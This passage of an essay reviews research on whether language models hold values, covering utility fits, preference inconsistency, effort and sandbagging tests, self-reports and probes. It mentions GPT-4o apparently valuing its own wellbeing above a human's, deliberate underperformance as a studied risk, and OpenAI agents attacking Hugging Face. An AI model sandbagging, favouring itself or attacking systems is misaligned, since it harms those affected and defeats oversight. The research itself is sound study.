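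Some of the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues calculated were disturbing. They implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people to another's. These exchange rates come from curves fitted to many separate choices, so they don't show that the model would accept such a trade if offered one.

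Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But as they acknowledge, their method mainly measures stated preferences, since nobody receives the option a model picks. The method uses economists' tests of consistency, but unlike a shopper on a budget, a model never has to give anything up.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether each model has only one ranking of outcomes. Researchers usually treat inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. If the noise is the same for every outcome, a model that picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke this rule in choices from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Differences in the prompt and the order of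 the options didn't explain the inconsistencies. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows some violations because it lets the noise differ between outcomes, but the inconsistencies had a structure that random noise wouldn't produce. This suggests that a model may switch between several rankings.

Numbers are also harder to keep consistent than choices. Someone who would pay £30 for a jacket and £20 for a hat should be indifferent between the jacket and the hat plus £10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to estimate such amounts for people and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This matters for an assistant that has to guess what its user wants, but it isn't evidence about the model's own values.

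### Working harder for a preferred outcome

A model's consistent ranking of outcomes might only express its opinions. If the ranking reflects what the model wants, the model should try harder when an outcome it prefers depends on its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models.

Zhou and Ackerman first fitted a utility function to each model's choices, and these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model ranked highly, and the other named one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which of the two resulting texts was better,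 without knowing what the sponsor had promised. In all, Zhou and Ackerman compared 8,400 pairs.

They also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Share of decided pairs won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not urging it | 76.8% |
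| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Urging the models to do better improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so they had room to improve. They also wrote worse when winning would have funded something harmful, so the sponsor did affect their writing. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the weaker texts may have been partial refusals.

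The made-up competition may not have been very convincing, so the experiment can't rule out that a model would work harder for an outcome it believed was real. But the result is evidence against the idea that a model automatically has a reason to try for an outcome it ranks highly. These rankings look like weak evidence of values by Watson's standard, which requires a value to incline its holder to act.

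### Advice, refusals and effort

The UK AI Security Institute found more signs that models act on their preferences, though in a particular way. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could, when a task served something it didn't favour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* tests whether the preferences of five leading models from two unnamed providers affect their behaviour at all, but doesn't measure sandbagging itself.

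They chose 72 possible donation recipients and asked each model which it preferred in every one of the 2,556 pairs, repeating each question five times. They then tested, in separate conversations, whether these preferences affected how the models behaved toward a simulated user. The table gives rank correlations with those preferences, where 1 means that two rankings are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated.

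| What the model did | Correlation with its preferences |
|---|---|
| Ranked 36 of the recipients directly | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advised a user which of two to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Divided $100,000 among the 36 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refused less often when asked for advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answered reading questions correctly to win money for the recipient | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear relationship in two |

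The reading questions came from BoolQ, a test in which a model reads a passage and answers yes or no. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings. The correlations measure how regularly accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose, so two of them look large even though the differences in accuracy were small. Slama and colleagues report that these differences were under one percentage point, or fewer than 95 of the 9,427 questions in the larger set. On complex tasks that required models to work as agents, they found no evidence that preferences made any difference.

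The correlations between the models' preferences and their donation advice are less surprising than they may seem, because a model that judges one charity better than another will probably both say it prefers that charity and recommend donating to it. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in the prompt for pairs that the decision was subjective, which they recognise may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals could have a similar explanation if the recipients the models ranked low were also more controversial and developers had trained the models to be careful about controversy.

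Even so, the advice matters on the steering account. If many people ask a model where to donate, its answers will move money toward the charities it ranks highly, whether or not the model wants this. But when the models answered reading questions, they didn't look for other ways to help those charities, and changing methods to reach the same result is the better sign of an aim.

*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In one task, models worked as agents toward a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. The statistics come from only 50 runs, minus refusals. Both findings could still be right, because the tasks were different and a model can keep trying longer without doing any better.

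### Asking the model

Questionnaires are a low-effort way to predict how a model will behave, so Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, ask when its answers can be trusted. One check is to compare a model's stated principles with its choices in specific situations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tried this with three models and a limited set of handwritten prompts. Claude, made by Anthropic, had to be left out of the comparison because its answers about its principles were too neutral.

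*Alignment Revisited* also suggests that systematic, context-dependent differences between future models' stated principles and their choices could be a sign of consciousness. That inference seems hasty, since a model can answer an abstract question and a concrete one differently just because it learned about each from different texts.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models expressed more concern for other people and the environment in tasks designed to measure their preferences than they showed in games. In three social dilemmas, they favoured their own payoff more strongly than their earlier answers had predicted. Mistakes could explain part of such a gap, as in the simulated fishery, so the paper estimated each model's preferences and decision errors together. The results also helped predict the model's choices in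 another game.

A model's choices under uncertainty depend on its beliefs as well as its values, so inferring its values requires separating the two. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for both its probability estimates and its decision, then work out how bad it would have to consider each kind of error for the decision to be reasonable. Suppose a model recommends a medical test whenever it reports a chance of disease above 10%. It then seems to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, because the expected harms are equal at 10% (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). But this inference relies on the model reporting its beliefs accurately. If it was really acting on a probability of 30% when it reported 10%, the ratio would be only about 2.3.

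Self-reports can't settle what a model values, but they can suggest goals that an observer wouldn't otherwise have thought to test. If the coin agent could talk and said it was trying to reach the end of the level, an observer could test that claim by moving the coin and seeing whether the agent still went to the end.

### Looking inside

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can keep a record of it. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by a group of OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in August 2026, it used the agents' recorded reasoning to help choose between rival readings of what they were trying to do. Such a record is partly a self-report, because training can affect what a model writes there too. But the model writes it while working on the task, so investigators can compare each step with what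 the model did next.

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs called *linear probes* to predict an outcome's fitted utility from these numbers. In larger models, the probes explained the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The model therefore contains information about the ranking, so the ranking is not just something the observer reads into the answers.

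But a model also needs to represent how good or bad things are to understand what people write about them. A probe might find that the model represents most people as preferring a cure for a disease to a flood, but that wouldn't show that the model wants either. A stronger test would change the numbers the probe reads and check whether the model's choices change too, and whether it works harder for whatever now ranks highest.

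Even an internal state that clearly represents value can be a poor predictor of what an agent will do. The coin agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. But when the agent could pass through the wall, it ran past the place where those estimates were highest.

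On Stalnaker's definition, the agent wanted to go right, because that is what it was disposed to do. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that it wanted to reach the wall, since he connects desire with learning from rewards, and the critic's estimates guided what the actor learned. Inspecting the agent shows that neither the actor nor the critic tracked the coin, but which of them holds the agent's values depends on what a desire is.
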